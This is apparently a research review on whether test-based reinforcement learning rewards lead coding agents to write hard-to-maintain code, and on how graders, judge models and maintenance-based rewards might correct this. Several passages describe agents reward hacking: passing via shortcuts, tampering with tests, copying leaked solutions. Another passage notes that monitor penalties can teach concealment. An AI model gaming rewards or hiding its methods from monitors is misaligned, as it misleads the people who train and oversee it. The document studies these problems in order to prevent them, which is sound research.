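About 1,215 of the 1,349 starting points with inherited failures, or 90%, came right after a task that failed its own tests. An end-of-episode reward using the same tests would have given the change from that task a zero. The first task failed in about 567 of 998 cases, and these account for all the failures inherited by second tasks, because the only earlier tests at that point are the first task's. About 648 second tasks then failed their own tests, and each left a failure for the third task to inherit. In 28% of the 1,349 cases, the agent had not produced a valid change.

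The remaining tenth follow a second task that passed its own tests while the first task's tests failed. In some of these cases, the first task had already failed and nobody had repaired it. So most of the 14-point gap comes from projects accepting wrong work and carrying on. That matters to anyone who runs agents without review, but it isn't evidence that the reward misses problems that appear later.

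The study's more relevant result is for agents that started from the developers' code, where the earlier tests pass. They solved 45.6% of later tasks, but kept the earlier tests passing as well in only 33.6%. About a quarter of the changes that solved the new task therefore broke something from an earlier one. A grader that ran only the new task's tests would have rewarded these changes. The pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench would catch only some of the breakages. A stricter grader could find them without waiting for later tasks, though, by running the earlier tests, which already exist.

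The study has one clear example of a change that earned full marks and caused failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks the `xrange` function that the library used. The developers had defined a replacement for the whole module, but the agent changed only the places that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code added from the project's later history then used `xrange` elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests on the third task failed with an error unrelated to the request. The example is partly a product of the replay, because the developers wrote the later code for a module that had the replacement. In a project that had adopted the agent's version, whoever added that code would probably have noticed the error at once.

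### Why the two studies disagree

CodeThread's largest loss (13.1 points) and SWE-Maintain's gap (14.0 points) are similar in size but measure different things. CodeThread includes only agent code that passes the existing tests, while SWE-Maintain's gap comes from code that fails them. The fair comparison is between CodeThread's average loss of about 5 points and SWE-Maintain's 2.7-point gain for passing code. These results still conflict, and several differences in study design could explain why.

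SWE-Maintain uses small projects and small tasks. The projects have a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' own changes had a median of 17 lines, so an agent has little room to do something different that affects later work. CodeThread's clearest losses are on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks span several files in large professional projects. CodeThread's follow-on issues also depend on the functions the agent rewrote, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain are unrelated to the earlier ones.

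The way the two studies select cases may also bias their results in opposite directions. The passing code in SWE-Maintain comes from tasks the agent had already solved, which tend to be easier. CodeThread's selection may count against the agent. The human functions leave the benchmark's issue unresolved by construction, and CodeThread discards any agent version that happens to resolve it, which may exclude some of the agents' best rewrites.

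Cuadron and Gupta's earlier result, that success on passing agent code stayed within four points of success on human code, is compatible with either study. The best reading for now is that passing agent code does not measurably lower the next agent's success rate in small projects and lowers it by perhaps five points in larger ones. The five-point figure is an average over all passing code. If a fifth of that code contained shortcuts, and they caused the whole loss, the success rate for tasks building on that fifth would fall by 25 points. Neither study shows how the loss is distributed.

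Both results could change over longer sequences of tasks. These studies used sequences of two or three, and small differences may add up. In the CodeThread cases that the judge model examined, the agent's changed behaviour was still present after the follow-on task 86% of the time. SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI follow agents for longer but do not repeat each later task on human-written code. CodeThread's models are no longer the strongest available, and SWE-Maintain used two cheaper ones, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In both studies, an agent does the later work. Duplicated or roundabout code may cause more trouble for a person who has to understand it before changing it, but testing that would require recruiting many developers.

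### Other possible causes

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both compare agents with people. Neither compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so even if CodeThread is right that agents' code makes later work harder, neither study shows whether the reward is responsible.

The habits may come from the text a model learned from. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an early test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 programs had security weaknesses. Copilot then ran on a model trained to predict code, before training on test results became standard. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of how defects pass from training code into generated code, includes a study that attributes the way models check inputs to styles learned from training code. Input checks are among the differences that predicted failure in CodeThread. Evidence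 about maintainability itself is thin. The same review cites one paper that links poor maintainability in training code to poor maintainability in generated code, but that paper proposes the link as an explanation without testing it.

Agents' limited ability could also explain why their changes make later work harder. An agent that does not understand why a function raises an error will not preserve that behaviour, whatever the reward. When Kadam tested thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. If reinforcement learning steadily eroded quality, one might expect these models to write less maintainable code, since they have usually had more of this training. But the models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

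Kadam also describes a flaw in GRPO's update formula that can make a model's outputs longer, especially the wrong ones, whatever the reward. This could produce wordier code, although Kadam found no study that measured the effect on code.

Finally, the agent may not have known what the user wanted. Instructions in SWE-Maintain have a median length of 24 words, and 137 of the 300 restate a short commit title. In 26% of the cases with inherited failures, the tests failed because of missing names or mismatched parameters, which an agent might easily get wrong if nobody had specified them. But vague instructions do not explain the study's main result, since the gap was 12.3 points for tasks with these brief instructions and 15.5 points for the others.

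### Training on unfair tests

Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among staff at a company that builds training environments, makes a more specific accusation against training. Cheap training tasks reuse tests scraped from public projects. Programmers wrote those tests to catch later mistakes in their own code, not to judge someone else's solution.

Suppose an issue asks for an extra text field in a form. The project's test looks for the field under an internal label that the issue never mentions, so a working field with a different label fails. Over many tasks like this, a model scores better if it guesses what the tests require and ignores whatever they don't measure, because ignoring it leaves more tokens for the rest of the task. The result may be a pop-up window that saves text correctly but closes and loses the text if the user drags the mouse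 past its edge while selecting a word.

Mechanize gives another example of waste that training doesn't account for. Agents often run a command that takes ten minutes and keep only the last ten lines of its output. If those lines don't contain what they need, they run the whole command again. Training limits the tokens an agent can use but doesn't penalize waiting, and telling the agent to stop doing this helps for only a few turns.

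Mechanize offers no measurements, and as a company that sells environments, it benefits if customers distrust cheap ones. Its account also combines two causes. The first is that agents skip work that no test measures. This is the argument that end-of-task rewards miss problems that appear later, with saved effort as the reason shortcuts score higher. The second is that agents guess at what unfair tests require, which developers could fix by repairing the tests, without any information about what happens later.

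Unfair tests, which reject correct fixes, are common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of training tasks. They had two language models look for such tests, and confirmed each suspicion by running a reasonable alternative fix that the test rejected. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had an unfair test. Many of these tasks do little harm, because the model never solves them and so learns nothing from them. But flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts it learned from.

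The opposite error, passing a faulty solution, was also common. Of 1,854 distinct solutions that passed, 26% demonstrably broke existing behaviour, and the audit was inconclusive for another 37%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different versions of the tasks. Replacing tasks that had unfair tests improved its success on new tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong solutions made no detectable difference. The added tests lowered the average reward by 13 points on the tasks that had them, but they lowered it by about as much when the researchers used them to regrade solutions from a model trained without them. So training with the added tests seems not to have made the model much less likely to make the mistakes they penalised.

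This is weak evidence against the idea that a missing penalty is easy to supply, because the run had only 80 steps and the added tests missed most of the wrong solutions. The benchmarks also measured success on tests, so they could have missed an improvement in maintainability.

### Models before and after training

Most published comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning measure working habits, and those improve. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 attempts from the start of a training run with 420 from the end. The agent reread a file it had edited in 98% of the later attempts, up from 74%, ran the test suite in 94%, up from 85%, and reproduced the failure before editing in 11%, up from 7%. In *CodeMidas* (2026), agents late in training explored more before their first edit and ran a wider range of checks after their last one. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its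 own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task, so a test-based reward would be expected to strengthen that habit.

Training can also make agents more careful with existing behaviour if the tests cover that behaviour. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a large open model with a reward that drops to zero if any existing test fails. They then read attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. One task was to stop a site's pages from shifting as they load. The original model had deleted two components it was supposed to keep, while the trained model listed what had to stay before it edited anything. These examples all come from the trained model's successes, so they do not show how often it is careful overall. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen work for Surge AI, which supplied the training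 tasks.

None of this shows how the code fares later. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest comparison. It trained small models to write single programs, using the same procedure with different rewards. Some tasks involved database queries, where the danger is *SQL injection*. If a program pastes a user's text straight into a query, an attacker can type in a command and the database will run it, even though the program works on ordinary input. For general programming tasks, the paper measured maintainability by whether a type checker, a tool that looks for missing or inconsistent data types, found any problems. These are the results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

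| Training | Database tasks: pass tests | Database tasks: no vulnerability found | General tasks: pass tests | General tasks: no type-check complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 88% | 59% | 16% |
| Reward from tests only | 87% | 6% | 67% | 15% |
| Reward from tests and program analysis | 86% | 100% | 67% | 92% |

Training on tests alone cut the number of programs with safe queries from 75 of 85 to 5. That is a log-odds shift of 4.8 towards the unsafe version, compared with 3 in the worked example. The model had written safe queries before this training, so neither its training text nor a lack of ability explains the change. Yao and colleagues do not say why unsafe queries scored better. Perhaps a query assembled as plain text is easier to get right. The two smaller models changed in the same way. On a broader set of security tasks, the decline for the 7-billion-parameter model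 was much smaller, from 39% to 35%.

Maintainability hardly changed. Type annotations rarely affect whether a test passes, so the reward neither favoured nor discouraged them, and the model handled them as poorly as before. The same training thus strongly reinforced a latent defect on one set of tasks but had little effect on another set. These are small models writing short programs, and a type check captures only a little of what makes code easy to change. But the database result shows that a test-based reward can create defects that the model would otherwise have avoided.

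*RLPF* (2026) supports the general point, though for a different quality, speed. It trained the same model on the same data with the same random seed and changed only the reward. The share of correct programs that were no faster than a baseline was 36.6% when the reward covered only correctness and 15.0% when it also covered speed.

### An experiment that would decide

No published study applies this kind of comparison to agents that maintain whole projects. A suitable experiment would combine the training method of Yao and colleagues with the follow-on tasks of CodeThread. It would compare three versions of one model: before reinforcement learning, after training on ordinary scraped tests, and after training on tests checked for fairness. The number of tasks, their difficulty and the training settings should match.

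Each version would attempt the same set of first tasks. The researchers would keep only the tasks that all three passed, so that differences in basic ability did not decide the outcome. One fixed agent would then attempt the same follow-on task on each version's code and on the human code, because a trained model might cope better with bad code and so hide the damage. The results should differ depending on which explanation is right.

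| Main cause | Code after training on ordinary tests, compared with before training | Effect of fair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward omits late costs and shortcuts score higher | Harder to build on | Little change |
| Unfair training tests | Harder to build on | Most of the damage disappears |
| Training text | About the same | Little change |
| Limited ability | Easier to build on, if training raises ability | Perhaps a small gain |

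A fourth version, trained with a reward that accounts for problems that appear later, would show whether that remedy works. It would not show whether the original reward caused those problems, because the new reward could also correct bad habits learned from training text. Determining whether the original reward is to blame requires a comparison with the model before reward training.

As a further check, researchers could take a sample of attempts at the same tasks from the training logs, label the shortcuts and clean fixes, and compare their average rewards. If the shortcuts score no higher, the reward did not make them more common.

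If paired runs disagree as often as they did in CodeThread, the experiment would need about 560 follow-on tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 3,500 to have the same chance of detecting a two-point difference.

Much of the material for this test already exists. Zhang and colleagues have trained the same model on original and on audited tasks, with three random seeds for each, and have released the task sets. For single programs, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses two open coding models, CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder-14B, whose starting models are also public. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) measures 19 checkpoints of another open model, from before training to step 1,950. Comparing these checkpoints would show whether a bad habit grows as training continues. The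 most informative models are inside AI companies. According to Mechanize, a company may have hundreds of internal checkpoints for every model it releases. The company could have the same agent build on code written by early and late checkpoints.

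## Can a stricter grader at the end of the task stand in for the future?

The cheapest remedy keeps the training loop and changes only the score. The grader still runs once, when the agent submits its work, but it also looks for signs of later trouble. An attempt then earns

r_i − ĉ_i

where ĉ_i is an estimate of the late cost c_i that the grader makes from the submitted code. Nobody has to wait three weeks or maintain anything. In the payments program, a grader could deduct points for the broad exception handler long before the bank writes its first comma.

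The estimate can be wrong about individual changes and still be useful. It has to be higher on average for code that later causes trouble, and this has to remain true while training rewards the model for lowering the estimate.

### Wider regression tests

A grader can run all of a project's regression tests, which check that earlier behaviour still works, instead of only those SWE-bench selects. That would catch many breakages like the ones in SWE-Maintain, where about a quarter of the changes that solved a new task broke something from an earlier one.

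More tests help only if they match the task's instruction. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) used a language model with access to the code and tests to check this for each training task. Compared with human labels, the best version found 87% of the well-matched tasks, and 76% of the tasks it accepted were well matched. Training on the filtered tasks improved a model's results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

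Code debt escapes even a complete and fair suite, so a grader also has to look at the code itself.

### Penalties from code metrics

Static analysers are programs that examine code without running it. They can count branches, find duplicated passages and list unused variables. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) made an early case for adding a quality score to the test reward, which doesn't measure maintainability or security.

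Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes how the company trains its commercial coding agent, deducting points for needless branching, duplicated logic, dead code and departures from the surrounding project's conventions. An agent that pasted the same correct fix into four import programs would lose points. On the Slop-Bench benchmark, the trained model scored 5.6 percentage points higher than the open model it started from, a relative gain of about 28%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other training.

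A reward that combines tests with quality metrics has to balance them carefully. In the review of 628 studies, Kadam found that training on a single automated quality score encourages models to game it, and that some reinforcement learning runs produced models that wrote trivial code. An empty function has no branches, duplication or dead code, so a reward for quality alone scores it higher than any real solution.

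Adding the test score does not fully solve this. Suppose that passing earns 1 and that the metrics deduct 0.3 from a typical serious attempt, whether or not it passes. On a task the model solves 20% of the time, a serious attempt earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, while an empty submission earns 0, so training would teach the model to give up on hard tasks. If the grader deducts points only from attempts that pass, a serious attempt earns 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 on average, which is better than submitting nothing.

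A metric can also improve without the code getting better. Kadam compared published techniques with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes several versions and a ranking based on an analyser picks one. Fine-tuning the model and sending it the analyser's warnings for repair each beat this simple method only on the number of warnings. A judge model rated the repaired code lower for every model tested. Of 66 techniques that Kadam compared directly, one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce.

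Metrics are also poor predictors of later trouble. Neither the complexity and length measures in CodeThread nor the six properties in SWE-Maintain helped predict when agent code would hinder the next task. A penalty on complexity may still be worth having for the sake of human readers, but the evidence so far gives little reason to treat it as an estimate of c_i.

### Complexity reports while the agent works

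*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents metrics as feedback, without any training. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a program measured the changed functions and inserted a short report before the next turn. The report listed every function whose *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through it, exceeded 6, and included an instruction to bring it under the limit. Some agents also got a list of changed lines that their own tests did not run. A control group received the same instructions after every turn but no measurements.

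The main outcome was *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions above 10:

E = Σ c√n over functions with c > 10, divided by Σ c√n over all functions

Here c is a function's complexity and n is its number of lines. On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs over several rounds, erosion in the control group ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 across the four models tested. With the complexity reports, it fell almost to zero for all four. Erosion fell less on a benchmark where agents rebuild Python libraries, and less still on updates to existing projects.

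An agent that keeps every function's complexity under 6 has zero erosion by definition, so the useful findings are that agents stayed under that limit and that their programs kept working. None of the four models showed a detectable change in success on hidden tests, though a small loss remains possible. On SlopCodeBench, the average change from complexity and coverage reports combined was −1.7 points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). Counting missing results as zero makes it −4.0, with an interval that excludes zero.

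It is less clear that the code became simpler. An agent can satisfy the limit by splitting a long function into pieces that are each used once. When Chapados and colleagues put such pieces back into the functions that called them, 3% to 46% of the difference in erosion remained, depending on the model and the benchmark. Some of the improvement was real, since total branching on SlopCodeBench fell by 14% to 21% for three of the models.

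These results did not come from training, since the models' parameters never changed. The agents wrote simpler code when a program reported which functions to fix, and the control group shows how they write without those reports. Training would have to make the habit last once the reports are gone. It would also optimize the metric much harder, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score over many updates, while an agent that gets a report makes one attempt to comply with it. If splitting functions into pieces is the easiest way to raise the score, the trained model will probably do it everywhere.

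### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A metric applies the same rule to every project, but whether a change is good often depends on the project. The maintainers know best, and they will have to work with the change afterwards. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

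Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Open-source maintainers write criteria for tasks in their own projects, and graders apply them partly with tests and partly with a judge model. According to Horthy, the agent loses points if the new tests it writes also pass on the old code, because such tests don't detect the problem they are meant to guard against.

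The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more *blocking* criteria. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the remaining criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that the instruction does not state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the instruction reports a bug in one place and parallel code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

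| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These scores are from the launch in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tasks grew along with the criteria, so we can't tell from the drop between versions how much of the difficulty comes from the quality criteria and how much from the size of the tasks.

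The last two rows of the table compare Kimi K3 with SWE-2, which Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes as Kimi K3 with further reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher on the older version and 6.2 points higher on the newer, stricter one. So the further training did not improve test results at the expense of what maintainers look for. However, Kimi K3 had already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and any damage from that would be present in both rows.

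The main obstacle to using such criteria as a reward is the developer time they require. More than 20 developers spent over 40 hours on each task they built. At that rate, writing criteria for the 7,249 tasks in Golubev and colleagues' collection would take about 145 working years. Maintainers also cannot foresee everything. They had accepted all 212 of the defective changes that Patel, Liao and colleagues collected.

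### Ranking the attempts that pass

A judge model can apply general criteria without a maintainer's help. Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi give the fullest published account of using such a judge in training. In their method, Gagar (Groupwise Agentic Grading for Advantage Redistribution), the tests still determine which attempts pass, and the judge only divides the credit among those that do.

When all attempts at a task have finished, the judge gets a workspace with the instruction, the project, every attempt's log and changes, and the test results. It can open files and run its own checks. Failed attempts are included because they show which requirements were easy to miss. Comparing several solutions also makes needless complexity easier to recognise. If one attempt solved the task in four lines, a forty-line attempt probably includes some lines that the task didn't require.

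The judge first looks for attempts that relied on a leaked solution and sets their reward to zero. It then gives each remaining pass a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with these weights:

- whether the approach deals with the cause of the problem (30%)
- whether the edits are in the right places and cover the required behaviour (25%)
- whether the change is no larger than necessary (20%)
- whether it avoids side effects (15%)
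- whether it fits the conventions of the project (10%)

Fixed rules sort the passing attempts into three tiers. An attempt with at least 4 on every criterion and no serious problem goes into the top tier. One with the lowest score for its approach, or with a workaround aimed at the tests, goes into the bottom tier. The weighted scores then order the attempts within each tier, and the judge may change that order if it can cite evidence. Each passing attempt gets a factor f_i: 1 for the best in the top tier and 0.9 for the rest of that tier, between 0.85 and 0.4 in the middle tier, and 0.2 in the bottom tier.

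The new advantage of a passing attempt is:

A_i = (1 − mean reward) × f_i / (average f of the passing attempts)

Failed attempts keep the advantage they had. In the payments program, four of the ten attempts passed. Suppose three of them contain the clean fix and one contains the broad handler. The mean reward is 0.4, so without the judge each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.60. The table shows what happens if the judge rates the three clean fixes as equally good and puts the handler in the middle or bottom tier.

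| Scoring | Factor of the handler | Advantage of each clean fix | Advantage of the handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | none | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Handler in middle tier | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.53 |
| Handler in bottom tier | 0.2 | +0.75 | +0.15 |

The two fixes, which were equal before, now receive different reinforcement, and the size of the difference depends on the tier. If the judge rates the handler as a poor approach but not the worst possible, the handler goes in the middle tier. As the only fix there, it gets a factor of 0.85, so the correction is slight.

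Dividing by the average f matters a great deal. Without it, a bottom-tier handler would have an advantage of 0.12 and the clean fixes would stay at 0.60, so the four passes would add up to 1.92, while the six failures would still add up to −2.40. A failed attempt pushes the model away from what it wrote without indicating what to write instead. If these pushes outweigh the reinforcement of successes, the model's output becomes more random.

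Dong and colleagues observed this when they trained a 310-billion-parameter model with and without the division. Without it, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of randomness, rose from 0.36 to 0.91 in 30 steps, and the average attempt grew from 47,000 tokens to 114,000. With it, entropy rose to 0.51 and the average length to 70,000 tokens. At step 28, the full method solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 56.2% without the division.

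Plain pass-or-fail training did worse still. Its DeepSWE score fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, where the researchers stopped it. Gagar continued training and peaked at 63.4%. Gagar's attempts were also shorter. Claude Opus 5 compared the quality of the two models' solutions to 30 tasks without knowing which model wrote each one. Gagar's solutions averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the other model's, and a Gagar solution ranked first in 65% of the groups.

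The quality result needs some caution. Claude Opus 5 is a different model from the judge used in training, but it applied the same five criteria. The comparison therefore shows that the trained model learned to satisfy those criteria, but not that anyone would find its code easier to build on. The final comparison also took place at step 28, when the pass-or-fail run was already breaking down.

Gagar leaves a larger gap when shortcuts pass more often than clean fixes. In the earlier worked example, where shortcuts passed 90% of the time and clean fixes 60%, pass-or-fail scoring gave shortcuts an average advantage of +0.24 and clean fixes −0.06. If a judge recognised every passing shortcut and always put it in the bottom tier, Gagar's formula would give about +0.01 and −0.003. Training would almost stop favouring shortcuts but would not start to discourage them. With a factor of 0.85, the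 averages would be +0.21 and −0.05, close to those from pass-or-fail scoring.

This happens because Gagar keeps the full penalty for failure, and clean fixes fail four times as often in this example. Subtracting 0.4 from the reward of each passing shortcut before taking the group's mean would give −0.05 and +0.01, which reverses the trend. Dong and colleagues point out that such a deduction changes the advantages of failed attempts and can make a passing attempt's advantage negative. Their experiment did not test this deduction, because the unstable version left the advantages out of balance, whereas subtracting the mean after the deduction would restore the balance.

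Gagar also has no effect when only one attempt solves a task, because there is no other successful attempt to compare it with. If every attempt passes, training still drops the group, even though quality is the only thing left to learn.

### Can a model judge what it does not write?

Horthy doubts that judge models can help much, because "if the model knew what good code looks like, it would probably write it". On this view, more review by agents can raise the minimum standard, but not above what the model has learned.

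The objection assumes that a model that can recognise bad code will avoid writing it. Horthy's main argument is a reason to doubt that. If training never penalised needless exception handlers, a model may keep writing them even though it could explain what is wrong with them. The agents that received complexity reports behaved this way, leaving overlong functions alone until a report listed them and then reworking most of them.

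Judging can also be easier than writing. A correct change may require a long search through a project, but one counterexample is enough to reject a wrong one. To reject the broad handler, a judge only needs to think of an amount the program cannot read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built from the same underlying model as its coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that the agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed.

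A judge used in training can also be given information that the agent did not have, such as a full statement of what the user wanted. It can be stricter than a reviewer that people use every day, because training can tolerate a number of false alarms that would make programmers stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate models for the two jobs.

The worked example shows how much error is tolerable. Suppose a passing solution is scored as a failure whenever the judge objects to it, and the judge wrongly objects to 10% of clean fixes. Clean fixes then score 0.54 on average, and the judge has to catch just over 40% of the passing shortcuts to make shortcuts score lower than that. If it wrongly objects to 30% of clean fixes, it has to catch about 53%. A mediocre judge can therefore reverse the trend at first, provided its mistakes are spread over all kinds of shortcut.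 If it always misses one kind, training will shift the model toward that kind, just as training on tests shifts it toward shortcuts the tests miss.

Blind spots of this sort are likely when the judge and the agent are the same model. When OpenAI's reviewer had less time to think, its accuracy fell faster on model-written code than on human code. Most of its known successes are bugs that somebody could confirm soon afterwards. The evidence on latent defects is therefore against Horthy. There is much less evidence about design, where problems may take months to appear, and nobody has shown that a judge's preferences predict which code will be easier to change.

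### What happens when the model improves?

A grader that works at the start of training may stop working later. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and a more capable model finds more ways to do it. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves. A good grader has to be practical to run on every attempt, reflect what the user wants, and withstand a model that exploits its weaknesses. The Qwen team maintains that existing graders manage at most two of the three. Tests can run on every attempt and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what users want. Judge models cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive to use on every attempt.

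The team's work on web pages shows how a judge model fails. One judge scored pages from screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human raters did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual pairs of pages. Ties may account for some of the disagreement. Training relies on comparisons between individual attempts, so a judge can rank models well and still give a poor reward. A model the team trained on judges of this type learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, did not have this problem.

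On ordinary programming tasks, the team labelled shortcuts in training logs and compared their pass rates. Overall, 60% of attempts passed, but when the agent tampered with the tests, only 47% did, so the reward did not favour tampering. When the agent found a copy of the original solution, 72% of attempts passed. These were only 4% of all attempts, but training would make them more common because they scored higher. Some of the difference may reflect which tasks the agent was attempting when it took each shortcut.

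The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and reduces the reward if it finds a forbidden pattern, such as opening the web page of the original fix. Periodically, a model reviews recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds those that recur to the list of forbidden patterns. The reported figures are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
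|---|---|---|
| Passed without a forbidden pattern | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a forbidden pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that copied its answers. But the figures depend on the monitor's list of tricks, so a trick that isn't on it counts as honest work. Penalties of this kind can also teach a model to conceal what it does.

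These shortcuts concern how the agent found its answer. The answer itself may be excellent code, since a maintainer wrote it. The team kept the grader useful by repeatedly looking for what it had missed, which worked because a visit to a forbidden web page shows up in the log the same day. But if an agent organises the payments program in a way that makes a fifth bank hard to add, a reviewer may see nothing wrong with it, and the grader's mistake comes to light only when somebody tries to add that bank.

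## Can later maintenance be played out inside training?

A training run could include the later task of adding that fifth bank. When an agent submits its change to the payments program, the training system copies the resulting code and has an agent carry out a second task on the copy. The outcome counts towards the score of the first change. This is *maintenance-based feedback*, a reward computed from how well follow-on tasks go on the agent's code. It measures some of the later problems that a stricter grader would have to estimate by inspecting the code.

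### The reward

The simplest version adds an average follow-on score to the usual reward:

R = r_1 + w × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K

Here r_1 is the end-of-episode reward for the first task, and s_k is the score on the k-th of K follow-on tasks (1 if its tests pass, 0 if not). The weight w sets how much later work counts relative to the first task.

The policy attempts the first task ten times, as in ordinary training. An attempt that fails keeps its reward of 0 and goes no further. For each attempt that passes, the system reveals the follow-on tasks one at a time, so the agent cannot tailor its first change to them. Hidden tests grade each stage and check that earlier features still work. The system then uses R instead of r_1 to compute the advantages of the first attempts.

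The follow-on tasks can form a chain, each starting from the result of the one before, or they can all start from the first change. A chain shows whether small problems add up, but a mistake on the second task also lowers the score on the third, and this counts against the first change. Starting every task from the first change avoids that problem and lets the tasks run in parallel.

Whether a follow-on task exposes a shortcut depends on the task. Asking the next agent to make the payments program accept amounts with commas would not separate the two fixes, because the instruction mentions the commas and the agent will remove them whichever version it inherits. A better task is to add a daily list of rows that the program could not import. With the clean fix, an unreadable amount raises an error, which the next agent can catch to list the row. The broad handler suppresses that error, so the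 row will be missing from the list unless the agent notices the handler and changes it.

Take the earlier group of ten, in which three clean fixes and one handler pass. Each gets four follow-on tasks. Three succeed on each clean fix and one on the handler, and w is 0.5. These are the advantages without division by the standard deviation:

| Reward | Clean fix | Handler | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
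| Pass or fail only | +0.600 | +0.600 | −0.400 |
| With follow-on bonus | +0.850 | +0.600 | −0.525 |
| With deduction for falling short of human code | +0.625 | +0.375 | −0.375 |

The bonus formula reinforces the clean fix more strongly, but it reinforces the handler as much as before because the handler also receives some bonus. The last row uses a different formula, R = r_1 − w × (b − mean follow-on score), where b is the mean follow-on score when the tasks start from the project's own fix (here 0.75). The paired runs in CodeThread (Patel and colleagues) and SWE-Maintain (Pan and colleagues) could provide this comparison.

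The choice of formula matters most when shortcuts pass more often than clean fixes. In the earlier example, shortcuts passed 90% of the time and clean fixes 60%. If the mean follow-on score is 0.25 for shortcuts and 0.75 for clean fixes, the bonus formula favours clean fixes only when w exceeds 1.33, while 0.67 is enough with the deduction.

### Who does the later work?

The *successor*, the agent that carries out the follow-on tasks, can be the policy itself. This requires no second model, and the follow-on attempts can also be rewarded and used for training. But the policy gets practice working with bad code, and as it improves, it may pass follow-on tasks on good and bad code alike. It may also settle on habits that suit only itself. Rewarding a policy for what a later copy achieves can also create unwanted incentives.

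If a fixed, separate model does the follow-on tasks, scores stay comparable as the policy changes, because that model's ability stays the same. But if it solves nearly all of the tasks or almost none, the scores hardly vary and provide little information about the code. The policy may also learn to write code that suits that model's quirks, which would be harder if several models from different developers did the tasks.

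CodeThread shows how hard it is to interpret results when a model has to build on its own earlier code. GPT-5 had no overall loss there, which may be because it wrote better code than the other models or because it was better at working with the code it had written.

### SlopCodeBench

The benchmark *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing match to this reward. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first stage, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, patterns that match the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite a lot of it later.

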